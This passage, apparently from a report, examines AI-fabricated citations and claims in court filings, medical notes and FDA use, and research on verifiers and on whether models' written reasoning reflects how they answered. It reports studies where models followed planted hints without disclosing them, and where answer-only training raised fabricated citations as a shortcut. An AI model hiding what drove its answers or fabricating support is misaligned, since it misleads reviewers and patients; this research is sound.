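False sources did change the outcome in one later case. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reported on 2 September that a federal judge had blocked new US health department rules that would have cut tens of millions of dollars from local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. The judge found that the policy relied on nonexistent studies that AI had apparently generated. The judge also criticised the department's use of real studies, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

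Grant rules take money from identifiable organisations. People who object can sue, which gives them a reason to check every source and requires a judge to respond. A policy report usually takes nothing directly from anyone, so its authors can replace the references, keep the conclusions and face little more than bad publicity or refunding part of their fee.

### Filings that only the regulator reads

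None of these documents is strictly a regulatory filing, which a company submits to an agency to meet a legal duty or obtain a decision. Examples include drug applications, patent applications and securities disclosures. Their absence from these cases is not evidence that filings contain fewer invented sources, because several of the ways people caught these errors would not work for filings.

A company applying for drug approval has no opponent. Competitors and patient groups might want to challenge its evidence, but the agency keeps most of a pending application confidential. Confidentiality also rules out the most convincing check in the three reports, asking the supposed authors. MacLeod could deny writing a paper only because the plan that cited it was public, and she would never have heard of the paper if a company had cited it in a confidential application.

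The agency's reviewers have good reason to spend most of their time on the company's trial data in the application, so a false reference in an introductory paragraph may go unnoticed and do little harm. The danger is greater when a company relies on published studies instead of its own trials, because a reviewer who does not open the references has not checked the evidence.

Other kinds of filing are easier for outsiders to check. Investors and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, can read a listed company's disclosures. Environmental and energy agencies often publish studies for comment before they decide, and local opponents may check them line by line. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, and a competitor may challenge the patent later. An invented source is therefore probably most likely to go uncorrected in a confidential filing that nobody outside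 the agency can contest.

Even when a regulator catches an invented source, the public may not find out. The agency can write privately to the company and ask for a correction, so there would be no published ruling to include in a database like Charlotin's.

### Elsa, the FDA's own assistant

Invented studies can also come from the regulator. On 2 June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, from scientific reviewers to investigators, after a pilot that Commissioner Marty Makary called very successful. Two days later, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found it accurate and helpful, while others had received wrong answers.

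In July, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One of them said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem and said that Elsa was no different from many other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

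These accounts give no error rate, and they do not show that an invented study ever affected a decision about a drug. The employees caught the errors they described, so checking worked in those cases. But the agency introduced Elsa to save time, and opening every study it mentions uses up some of the time saved. A reviewer who is too busy to do that is in the situation the employee warned about.

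Makary also told CNN that most staff were using Elsa for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. This may have been meant as reassurance, since he had earlier said that Elsa would revolutionise drug approvals. However, a language model asked to find studies may supply one that does not exist.

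## Experiments that check each reasoning step

Checking only the conclusion and whether the sources exist leaves out the intermediate claims, where small error rates add up. Suppose an argument has ten steps and the record supports each with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The chance that it supports all ten is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%, so about 26% of such arguments contain at least one unsupported step. Reducing that share to 5% would require a probability of about 0.995 for each step.

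The 26% figure holds only if errors are independent. Errors in real documents tend to cluster, as they do in scribes' notes, and if they all fell in the same arguments, only 3% of arguments would contain one. An error also breaks a chain in which each step depends on the last, but an argument that gives two separate reasons for its conclusion can survive the loss of one.

A checker's mistakes also add up over the steps of an argument. Suppose it catches nine out of ten unsupported steps and wrongly flags one sound step in twenty. The share of ten-step arguments with an unflagged unsupported step falls from 26% to about 3%. But the checker also raises at least one false alarm in 40% of entirely sound arguments, and someone has to look into each false alarm.

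### EviGen: a verifier trained on planted errors

*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a patient's record to predict an outcome, such as death within a year or a later diagnosis of ADHD. One part of the system, trained on the outcomes of past patients, selects passages from the record and calculates a probability. A language model then writes a rationale for the prediction from the passages that affected the probability most. For each factor, it must give a word-for-word quotation, a reference to the source note and brief reasoning.

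A second language model, the verifier, reads the rationale alongside the selected passages. After each reasoning step, it estimates the probability that the step is correct and labels doubtful steps with one of five error types: an invented clinical claim, an altered detail, a vague statement in place of a specific one, a changed score for a factor's influence, or a citation moved to the wrong document. The Duke University team trained the verifier on about 167,000 rationales. Nearly all were copies in which the team had used GPT-4o-mini to corrupt three to seven steps.

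The verifier scored 0.978 at detecting such planted errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It correctly classified the type of error for 88% of the steps it flagged.

The evidence on natural errors is much weaker. The team had a model write ten rationales for each of 300 patients, ranked them by the verifier's scores, and had a model judge decide which were faithful. The judge passed 42% of the lowest-ranked rationales and an average of 54% across the other nine ranks. But it passed 57% of the top-ranked rationales, less than the 60% it passed of the second-ranked ones. The verifier seems able to identify some of the worst rationales, but choosing its top-ranked rationale is only slightly better than choosing at random.

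One likely reason is that the verifier learned to recognise the particular ways GPT-4o-mini corrupts text. A language model also wrote the rationales labelled correct in training, so some of those labels were probably wrong. The verifier receives only the selected passages, so it cannot detect when an unselected note contradicts a step. Li and colleagues call it a preliminary screening tool and have not tested whether its flags help human reviewers.

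The main evaluation, which does not use the verifier, shows how errors accumulate across checks. Each rationale has five factors, and each factor gets four checks: whether the cited note exists, whether it contains the quotation, whether the reasoning follows from the quotation, and whether the reasoning adds new facts. Two more checks cover the closing summary. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the rationales about mortality, 56.3% passed all 22 checks. If the checks were independent, that would mean a pass rate of 97.4% on each one. When the same model had to work from the full record, 32.0% of its rationales passed.

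A prediction can still be poor when its rationale passes every check. EviGen's ADHD predictions scored 0.704 on the same scale from chance to perfect, which means that many children whose rationales contain accurate quotations about risk factors will never receive the diagnosis.

### LawThinker: a check after every search

*LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model reaching the right answer through a wrong step. A man who has paid child support learns that he is not the father and asks whether he can reclaim the money. A model working without checks said yes and cited Article 985 of China's Civil Code, apparently because the article's wording matched. The researchers say the answer is right but the correct basis is Article 122.

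The LawThinker system researches Chinese law by alternating between reasoning and searching. A step is the reasoning that leads up to one search. Whenever a search returns a result, software outside the model starts a verifier, which receives the step, the result and the conversation so far. The verifier can look up the full text of a cited article in a database of 55,347 provisions. It can also assess whether the article fits the facts, whether a criminal charge matches the statute, and whether the procedure and document format are right. The verifier is the same language model that does the research, Qwen3-32B, with a separate instruction and no special training.

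Yang and colleagues require the check because they think a model cannot use reflection to detect a statute it has invented. The model can compare the statute only with the memory that produced it, and it tends to treat what it has already written as settled. Schwartz had this problem in *Mata*, when ChatGPT responded that its invented case was real.

The argument is slightly too strong. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose a guess, as when one gave Kalai and colleagues three different dates for one birthday. But differing answers only raise suspicion, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer, so someone still has to look up the statute. The argument also applies to part of LawThinker itself. Its database lookup brings in outside evidence, but the same model judges whether an article fits the facts.

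The tests covered 508 simulated legal tasks, from answering questions to conducting a trial. The table compares the system with the same model working alone and with Search-o1, a method that searches but doesn't require a check.

| Score out of 100 | Model alone | Search-o1 | LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of a complaint | 71.4 | 53.3 | 87.7 |
| Format of a defence | 30.8 | 42.7 | 81.4 |
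| Procedure in a civil trial | 42.5 | 40.6 | 50.3 |
| Statutes cited in a civil judgment | 17.3 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Statutes cited in a criminal judgment | 33.9 | 39.5 | 40.4 |

LawThinker's largest gains are in format, which is useful but has little to do with whether the law supports the argument. Its scores for cited statutes remain low and are at most two points above Search-o1's. Those scores reflect completeness as well as correctness, so some of the shortfall may come from statutes that the system failed to cite, which checking each article it found would not reveal. The definition of a step also excludes text that the model writes after its last search, so that text does not trigger a check.

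*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) applies a stricter rule to Indian law. The system rejects an answer unless it can trace the citations through a map of linked judgments, and after two failed revisions it declines to answer. The map in the trial covered only 51 Supreme Court judgments, so a "valid" answer is one that those judgments support, and a rejection may only mean that the right case is missing.

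### MedAgent-R1: rewards for answers and for citations

Researchers can also use a checker while they train the model that writes the argument. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions by searching guidelines, drug information and research abstracts. Before answering, the model writes a summary of the evidence, in which each claim is a step and should cite a numbered search result.

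All versions started from the same training on good examples. One was then rewarded only for right answers. The full version was rewarded for a right answer only if every claim in its summary also passed a support check. A separate language model read each claim and the results it cited, then estimated the probability that the results supported the claim. A claim had to score above 0.7 to pass, and a claim with no citation scored zero.

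Leaving aside two small terms for how the model searches, the total reward is 1 for an accepted right answer plus half the faithfulness score. That score is the average over all claims if every claim passes, and −0.5 if any claim fails. A right answer whose claims all pass and average 0.9 therefore earns 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. If one claim fails, the same answer also loses the 1 and earns −0.25. A wrong answer whose claims all pass with the same average earns 0.45, so the training favours it over a right answer with one failed claim.

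Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the fabrication rate from 16.5% to 31.8%. The full version had an accuracy of 75.1% and a fabrication rate of 4.7%. GPT-4o, a much larger model using the same search tools, had an accuracy of 84.3% and a fabrication rate of 8.8%.

In these figures, "fabrication" covers any claim that has no citation or whose cited results do not support it, so even a true statement without a citation counts. GPT-5.5 made these judgements, and two physicians who reviewed 300 cited claims agreed with it 91.3% of the time.

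One test case is a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes and a past heart attack. Both versions recommended metformin with empagliflozin, which the researchers considered correct. After retrieving one guideline, the version trained only on answers added from memory that drugs in empagliflozin's class had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. In that trial, those events fell by 14%, while deaths from cardiovascular causes fell by 38%. The full version looked up the trial and reported the 38% correctly.

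Chen and colleagues explain the rise in fabrication as a shortcut, since answering from memory and adding citations afterwards takes less work than reading the evidence, and a reward for the answer alone does not penalise it. Magesh and colleagues suspected something similar of Westlaw's research tool. The experiment shows that an improvement in accuracy can hide a decline in the quality of citations. It covers only small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so it does not show that commercial products have this problem.

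### How much inference should an auditor allow?

The physicians and the model judge, GPT-5.5, disagreed mainly about claims that required one step of medical inference. The physicians accepted 82% of these, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. In one example, the source described a drug as "not recommended if eGFR < 30" (eGFR is a measure of kidney function), and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose change.

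This does not follow from the source, though a doctor who knows the drug may find it obvious. A drug can be unsuitable below 30 and still need a lower dose at 50. For empagliflozin, the full version of MedAgent-R1 found the missing support in a label that explicitly ruled out any dose adjustment above 30. The stricter judge's objection was therefore reasonable, but a reviewer who rejected every inference of this kind would flag much of what doctors normally write.

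A fair standard could allow an inference if the reader can state the missing premise and check it. Arithmetic meets this test, so the lawyer may say that the hotel's first complaint came 48 days after the delivery slip, even though no document in the file contains that number. A premise from general medicine is acceptable if a standard reference confirms it, and the document should cite that reference if the premise affects treatment. A premise about a patient has to come from that patient's record. Earache and muffled hearing make a red eardrum likely, but an auditor should still reject a claim that the eardrum was red if nobody examined it.

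General premises need checking too. A sample EviGen rationale quotes a note that a boy was an "ex-32 weeker", meaning born at 32 weeks. It calls this "very preterm" and links it to ADHD through altered brain development. The quotation doesn't mention brain development, so a judge that allows no added facts should reject the step. A more lenient reviewer might accept the link to ADHD as general knowledge but should question the term "very preterm", because the World Health Organization uses it for births before 32 weeks.

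### Claims that fail only in combination

Some arguments contain a false step even though every fact they cite is true. Suppose the file on the chairs contains two delivery slips for twenty chairs each, one dated 3 March and the other 10 April. The lawyer correctly writes that the hotel received forty chairs, that delivery began on 3 March, and that the first complaint came on 20 April. The lawyer then says that the hotel kept forty chairs for 48 days without complaint, which is false for the twenty delivered on 10 April.

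Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested whether language models notice such errors. They started with true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts, and had a model map how each claim followed from individual facts. They then changed one relationship between the facts, for example by extending a finding to too broad a group, but kept the facts the same. After people removed unclear cases, about 200 false claims remained for each kind of source.

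All eight commercial models tested accepted these claims more often than ordinary false claims, in which a single prominent detail is wrong. The table gives four models' results on clinical trials.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Claims false only in combination rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
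| o4-mini | 86.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |

Across all eight models, the drop on clinical trials ranged from 5.4 to 14.2 percentage points. On charts it reached 26.7 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The researchers think models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest if that part is right.

The main difficulty seems to be working out how the facts fit together, rather than finding them. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently improve the results, but also explaining how the facts fitted together did. A stricter instruction was less useful. When told to split each claim into parts and reject anything without positive support, Gemini 3.0 Flash caught more false claims but also rejected more true ones. The two models in the table that caught the most false combinations also rejected the most true claims, so part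 of their advantage may come from rejecting more claims overall.

This is a problem for any audit that splits a document into single statements, as VeriFact does. If the auditor checks only the three facts about the chairs, all of them pass. The auditor also has to keep the statement that the hotel kept forty chairs for 48 days as a separate claim and compare it with both delivery slips together.

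### Grounded reasons that did not produce the answer

Even if the record supports every step and every combination of steps, the written reasons may not describe how the system reached its answer. In EviGen, one program calculates the probability, and a language model then receives that number and writes reasons for it. The scores attached to the passages come from the first program, but the sentences about brain development do not describe anything it calculated.

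A gap between an answer and the reasons given for it is harder to see when a single model produces both. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify what a model stated but not why. Researchers therefore have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

One method is to slip a hint into the question, as Yanda Chen and others did in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

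*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) did the same with 100 medical exam questions and three commercial models from 2025. When the prompt named a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Models unsurprisingly follow direct statements from their users, and subtler hints might have less effect. But a reader who saw only the explanation would usually not learn that a hint had influenced the answer.

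Another method is to remove a stated reason and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each step, then blanked out one quoted passage at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models didn't use the passages they quoted, because a diagnosis based on five findings can stay the same when any one of them is removed.

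The researchers also report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them. That result compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT started with only eight wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted sentences from models' reasoning and found large differences between models. On medical questions, deleting one sentence changed the answer less than 2% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 24% for o4-mini and 48% for Grok 4 in its reasoning mode. The results also depend on the task. On the five other tasks, deleting a sentence changed o4-mini's answer 74% to 88% of the time.

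Basu and Chakraborty also found that a model can need to write out its reasoning even when its answers don't depend on any single step. Kimi K2.5 solved 96% of a set of maths problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly, yet deleting one step changed only about 1% of its answers. They conclude that such a model's answers deserve more trust than its explanations. That seems reasonable, though the remaining steps may have contained enough information to replace the deleted one.

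In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute illness and gave the same answer. Across 11 models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. Most of these models are small and old, and some of the changes, such as a different age or sex, may not have deserved a mention. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the changes they reviewed, so keeping the answer was usually acceptable. The mountain sickness example is more worrying because the model reasoned about a different question from the one it received.

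A right answer does not show that the reasoning behind it is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, on 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. This may be because a model recalls the answers to easy questions and doesn't need the steps it writes. That would fit the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, for which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Emmons and others and one by Sydney Von Arx. Hard cases may therefore give better evidence of how a model reasons than routine ones do.

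MedAgent-R1 tests more directly whether a model uses its sources. Chen and colleagues replaced its search results with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by only 5.2 points in the version trained on answers alone, which suggests that it answered largely from memory. The full version lost 16.6 points, so its answers depended much more on what it had read. That dependence is a weakness when the search fails, since the full version then did worse than the other. Chen and colleagues also say that their training can only enforce a match between claims and sources, and cannot guarantee that the sources caused any particular answer.

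### When this matters to a reader

A judge who can open the cited cases, or a doctor who can examine the patient, can check the system's answer directly, so how the system reached it matters little to them.

Whether a stated reason affected the recommendation matters more when someone uses the reasons to predict what the system will do next. Suppose hospital staff read fifty recommendations for a drug, each of which correctly mentions that the patient's kidneys are healthy. They may conclude that the system would withhold the drug from a patient with kidney failure. If kidney function never affected the recommendations, that conclusion is wrong, and auditing the fifty documents would not reveal the error. To find it, the staff would have to change the kidney result in a test record and see whether the recommendation changes.

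Something outside the record can also influence a model's conclusion. A company could tell a model to conclude that a side effect had nothing to do with its drug, and the results on hints suggest that the model might comply without mentioning the instruction. Every study in the resulting report could still be real and accurately described. Readers of a safety report expect a balanced account, unlike readers of a legal brief, who expect a one-sided argument and usually hear from the other side. An auditor can look for such an influence by checking whether the report omits evidence in the record against its conclusion.

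European data protection law also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Basu and Chakraborty argue that such rules cannot distinguish reasons a model used from reasons it merely wrote down. Someone who has lost a benefit because of such a decision needs to know which factor decided it, because disproving a reason that played no part will not change the result.

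## Whether review before signing catches fabricated claims

In law and medicine, a professional reads and signs the draft and, unlike the automatic checkers described so far, is responsible for it. Judges, patients and other doctors rely on that person to have caught anything false.

### The case for relying on the signer

This arrangement is useful because it makes clear who must answer for a false claim. Unlike ChatGPT, the lawyer who signed the brief can be questioned under oath. Senator Chuck Grassley applied the same principle to the courts, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*: "Attorneys' names go on their filings, just as judges' names go on their orders."

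Rule 11 already requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, whoever or whatever wrote the draft. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, a Seventh Circuit decision from the same spring. Both courts applied the ordinary duties of competence and candour, but they differed over punishment. The Seventh Circuit only admonished the lawyer, whose few invented citations had not affected the outcome.

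A general duty also avoids the need to define AI. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, points out that common research tools now have AI built in and that users cannot avoid it. A lawyer could break a rule against "using AI" without knowing it.

Signers also have information that checking software cannot get. A doctor knows whether she looked in the patient's ear, even if the transcript has no record of it. A lawyer who has worked on a case for two years should notice when a draft misstates the client's position.

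This shows that signers ought to catch false claims and often could, but whether they do depends on how they review the draft before signing.

### Two court orders that skipped review

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings containing AI-generated errors. Judge Neals had issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case against CorMedix. Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order on 20 July that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the faulty rulings.

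In letters that October, the judges answered Grassley's questions about what had happened. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on the CorMedix opinion. Neals had only an unwritten rule against this, and the intern told nobody. In Mississippi, according to Wingate (2025), a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information in the court's file. Both judges wrote that their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. They said that in each case an early draft had reached the public docket by mistake before any of that review took place.

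If these accounts are right, nobody reviewed the drafts, so the two cases do not test whether review catches fabricated claims. They show that an order can be issued under a judge's name without the checks that readers assume it has had.

The accounts are hard for outsiders to verify. The letters are dated a day apart and share several nearly identical sentences, so the judges or their advisers probably worked from a common text. A signer can also misuse the explanation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an assistant US attorney who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that AI had produced the errors. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Neals and Wingate, by contrast, disclosed the AI use.

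In both cases, the losing side found the errors in the judge's order. Defence lawyers wrote to Neals 22 days after the CorMedix opinion appeared. In Mississippi, the state's lawyers asked for a clarification, and Wingate replaced the order within three days.

Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical". He later said he meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the result. Lawyers and consultants have offered a similar defence for their own false sources, and his has the same weakness. A court order binds people partly because of what it finds about them, so a false statement about a party is a fault in the reasoning even if the result is right.

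Neals responded by putting the AI policy in writing and strengthening the review of opinions. Wingate's remedy is more concrete. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before the judge receives it, and staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft. Printing the cases confirms that they exist and gives the judge the text for checking quotations and holdings.

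Printed cases would not reveal every error, however. The errors in the two orders included misidentified individuals, according to *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026). To catch those, a clerk has to compare the draft with the court's file, as with the false statements about the record in *Fletcher*.

### Two law firms with policies and training

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, filed an emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026. The Global Legal Post reported that the motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code (*Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*). Legal Cheek reported that it also misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors.

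Sullivan & Cromwell's guidance told lawyers to verify AI-generated material rigorously. In a letter of apology on 18 April, the partner Andrew Dietderich admitted that "the Firm's policies on the use of AI were not followed", according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bar & Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell AI hallucination* reports that the firm's standard review before filing also failed to detect the errors.

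The failure of the standard review is more informative than the policy violation. Someone in a hurry may skip a rule, but here other people reviewed the motion and still missed the errors. A reviewer who looked up every cited authority would have noticed that a case did not exist. The reviewers therefore probably checked the argument and presentation, and left the authorities to whoever had drafted the motion.

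The firm checked its filings thoroughly once it had a reason to. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm gave the judge a list of the errors, reviewed all its filings in the matter, and found no other errors that it attributed to AI.

The brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware case in which a lawyer removed false quotation marks but kept the false claims, also came from a well-prepared firm. Under a July 2025 policy at Richards, Layton & Finger, an experienced lawyer had to check that anything AI produced was accurate and complete, and over 200 of the firm's staff had taken training in AI ethics. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, which he used to help draft and condense arguments. Rollo gave the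 citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

Rollo's attempted correction is stronger evidence against relying on the signer than his original mistake. On 27 January 2026, the opponents told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Rollo filed a corrected version the next day, but it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage an entity on others' behalf nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) found no such idea in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

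On 29 January, Rollo wrote to the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". The other side had already complained in writing, so he had good reason to read the cases. When Will ordered him to explain, he was asked, among other things, whether he had personally reviewed the judgments before filing the correction.

In November, Will fined Rollo $2,500 but did not hold the firm jointly responsible, treating its policy and training as exceptional circumstances. Will did not order further training for Rollo, who already led the firm's internal courses. Sparing the firm was fair in one sense, because it had done most of what anyone recommends. But under this decision, a policy can protect a firm from a sanction even when nobody follows it. A firm that wants that protection has much more reason to write a policy and run courses than to check whether its lawyers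 open the cases they cite.

### A page the signer did not read

A patent case in Delaware tests the argument that signers know the matter better than anyone. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Judge Choe-Groves describes how the lawyer for Disruptive Resources used an AI system called Strongsuit to draft a reply brief in 2026. He moved from section to section as he edited and believed he had covered the whole brief, but he had missed a one-page section. It proposed a different meaning for the patent's terms from the one his client had been arguing for.

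No database could have flagged this error, since it did not depend on a false citation. The lawyer knew the case well enough to catch it, but he had not read the page before filing and found the error only afterward. By then the opponents had responded to the mistaken argument, and they had to withdraw their response. Choe-Groves imposed no sanction because the lawyer had disclosed the errors quickly and had not cited invented cases.

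### Five signatures on one brief

A brief signed by more lawyers does not necessarily get more checking. In July 2025, five lawyers signed two briefs for a patent owner, Lexos Media, and none of them verified the authorities cited. The US District Court for the District of Kansas describes what each lawyer did in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026).

The main drafter, Sandeep Seth, had a difficult point to argue because Lexos's expert had used an incomplete definition of a term in the patent. The opponent wanted the court to exclude the expert's evidence. Seth asked ChatGPT for cases consistent with the facts, and later told it to take the role of a judge and write an order refusing to exclude the evidence, with case law to support that conclusion.

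The resulting brief cited *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, which does not exist, and attributed invented sentences to several real judgments. According to the brief, one of these, *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, meant that a court should not exclude an expert merely for using the wrong definition. In the real case, the appeals court upheld the exclusion of expert evidence that relied on a wrong definition.

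Two of the other signers, Christopher Joe and Kenneth Kula, had read neither brief. Michael Doell, a junior lawyer, added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical changes to the worse one, and nobody expected him to question the law in a draft by someone with 30 years' experience. Joe's firm did not allow AI, but Seth worked at a different firm, so the ban did not apply to the problematic text.

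The fifth signer, David Cooper, did read both briefs in full. He was local counsel, a member of the Kansas bar whom out-of-state lawyers need in order to file there, and he received the drafts on the day they were due. He declared that "none of the quotes or citations drew [his] attention", so he did not check any of them.

Cooper had appeared in that court many times over 25 years, and he had noticed and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft in the same case. That kind of error is visible on the page, but an invented quotation looks like any other, so a reader who checks only what seems suspicious will miss it. This suggests that careful reading is a poor substitute for opening the source, even for an experienced reader.

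The five lawyers did not decide independently whether to check the cases. Four left the checking to someone else, and Seth did not do it, though he said he had meant to. If each had independently had an even chance of opening a particular case, the chance that nobody opened it would have been about 3%. The extra names gave the court more reason for confidence, but they did not make it more likely that someone would check.

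The judge held that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check, and noted that Joe and Kula did not have to sign. Seth had to pay $5,000 and Joe and Kula $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). The judge also sanctioned Cooper but released Doell, whose superiors had put him in an untenable position.

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, after the court discovered AI-generated authorities in a brief from the previous year. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them but not against the local counsel. He said that he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

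A court can reasonably reward a lawyer for accepting blame, but it should not treat late delivery as an excuse. If it did, the lawyers who drafted the brief would lose little by sending it late, and so would local counsel by signing it unchecked. The Kansas judge noted that a local lawyer's signature gives a filing "a presumption of legitimacy". A lawyer who has no time to check can refuse to sign or ask for an extension, but nobody in *Lexos* asked for one.

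These cases cannot show how often signers miss fabricated claims. When a lawyer finds a fake case in a draft and deletes it, nobody outside the office hears about it, so the public record contains almost none of the successes. It also lacks many of the failures. In one motion to dismiss, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight instances of faulty authority. The opponent had pointed out only one false quotation, and a less attentive court might have missed the rest.

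### What doctors' own corrections show

Medicine has much better data on how doctors edit AI drafts than on the errors they miss. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) covers 79 clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii who used the Abridge scribe for three months and produced more than 25,600 notes. The clinicians checked each note before it entered the patient's record.

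The clinicians also rated 494 of the drafts. They gave one of the top two scores out of five to 86.6% of these for accuracy and to 82.5% for thoroughness, which covered missing information. They left 21.1% of the drafts unchanged and edited less than a quarter of the text in 83.6%. Since they changed nearly four drafts in five, they were evidently not just accepting whatever the software wrote.

Clinicians' ratings of the scribe's drafts do not show that the signed notes were accurate. Harvey and colleagues assessed the scribe's safety by asking the same clinicians who were supposed to catch its errors. If a clinician overlooked an invented allergy, the draft would get a high accuracy score and the allergy would go into the record. The clinicians rated only 494 drafts, about 2% of the notes, and they may have been more careful with drafts they knew they would rate.

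Some evidence suggests that doctors overlook errors. In one of the vendors' studies described earlier, clinicians working without help found errors in far fewer AI notes than an automated reviewer did, though some of that gap may be due to false alarms by the software. The mistakes that patients in England caught also suggest that doctors miss errors.

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reader corrects, which the Hawaii pilot did not do. Suppose doctors receive 100 drafts with one dangerous error each and correct 70 of them. If 10% of ordinary drafts contained such an error and the doctors were equally alert, about 3% of signed notes would still have one. Doctors may well be less alert in practice, because participants in an experiment know that someone is watching and soon learn to expect errors. The test would then overstate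 how much review catches in an ordinary clinic.

The wording of the task also matters. A doctor asked whether a draft is good enough to send may miss a false detail that the same doctor would find if asked to compare each line with the transcript. A useful experiment would test both instructions and include omissions, which the signer can notice only by remembering what is missing.

### What checking costs

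Checking an AI draft uses up some of the time the draft saves. In Hawaii, the 45 clinicians who used the scribe most cut their average time on notes from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, saving 13.6 minutes a day.

Their notes averaged 6,121 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary 250 words a minute. That leaves a little over a minute and a half to make all corrections and compare the note with what the patient said. If a proper comparison took two minutes longer, the clinician would spend more time on each note than before using the scribe.

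This estimate is rough. Notes often contain text carried over from earlier visits, which a doctor may reasonably skim, and a doctor who checks a note right after the appointment can compare much of it with memory. The clinicians also reported that writing notes had become far less tiring, a benefit separate from the time saved. Still, if a hospital expects to keep the full minute and a half of saved time, doctors will have little time to check notes line by line.

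The Seventh Circuit remarked that citation checking is "easier now than ever". That is true of checking that a case exists, which takes about a minute with a good database. If a brief cites 30 cases, looking them all up would take about half an hour, but reading enough of each to test what the brief claims would take seven and a half hours, at 15 minutes a case.

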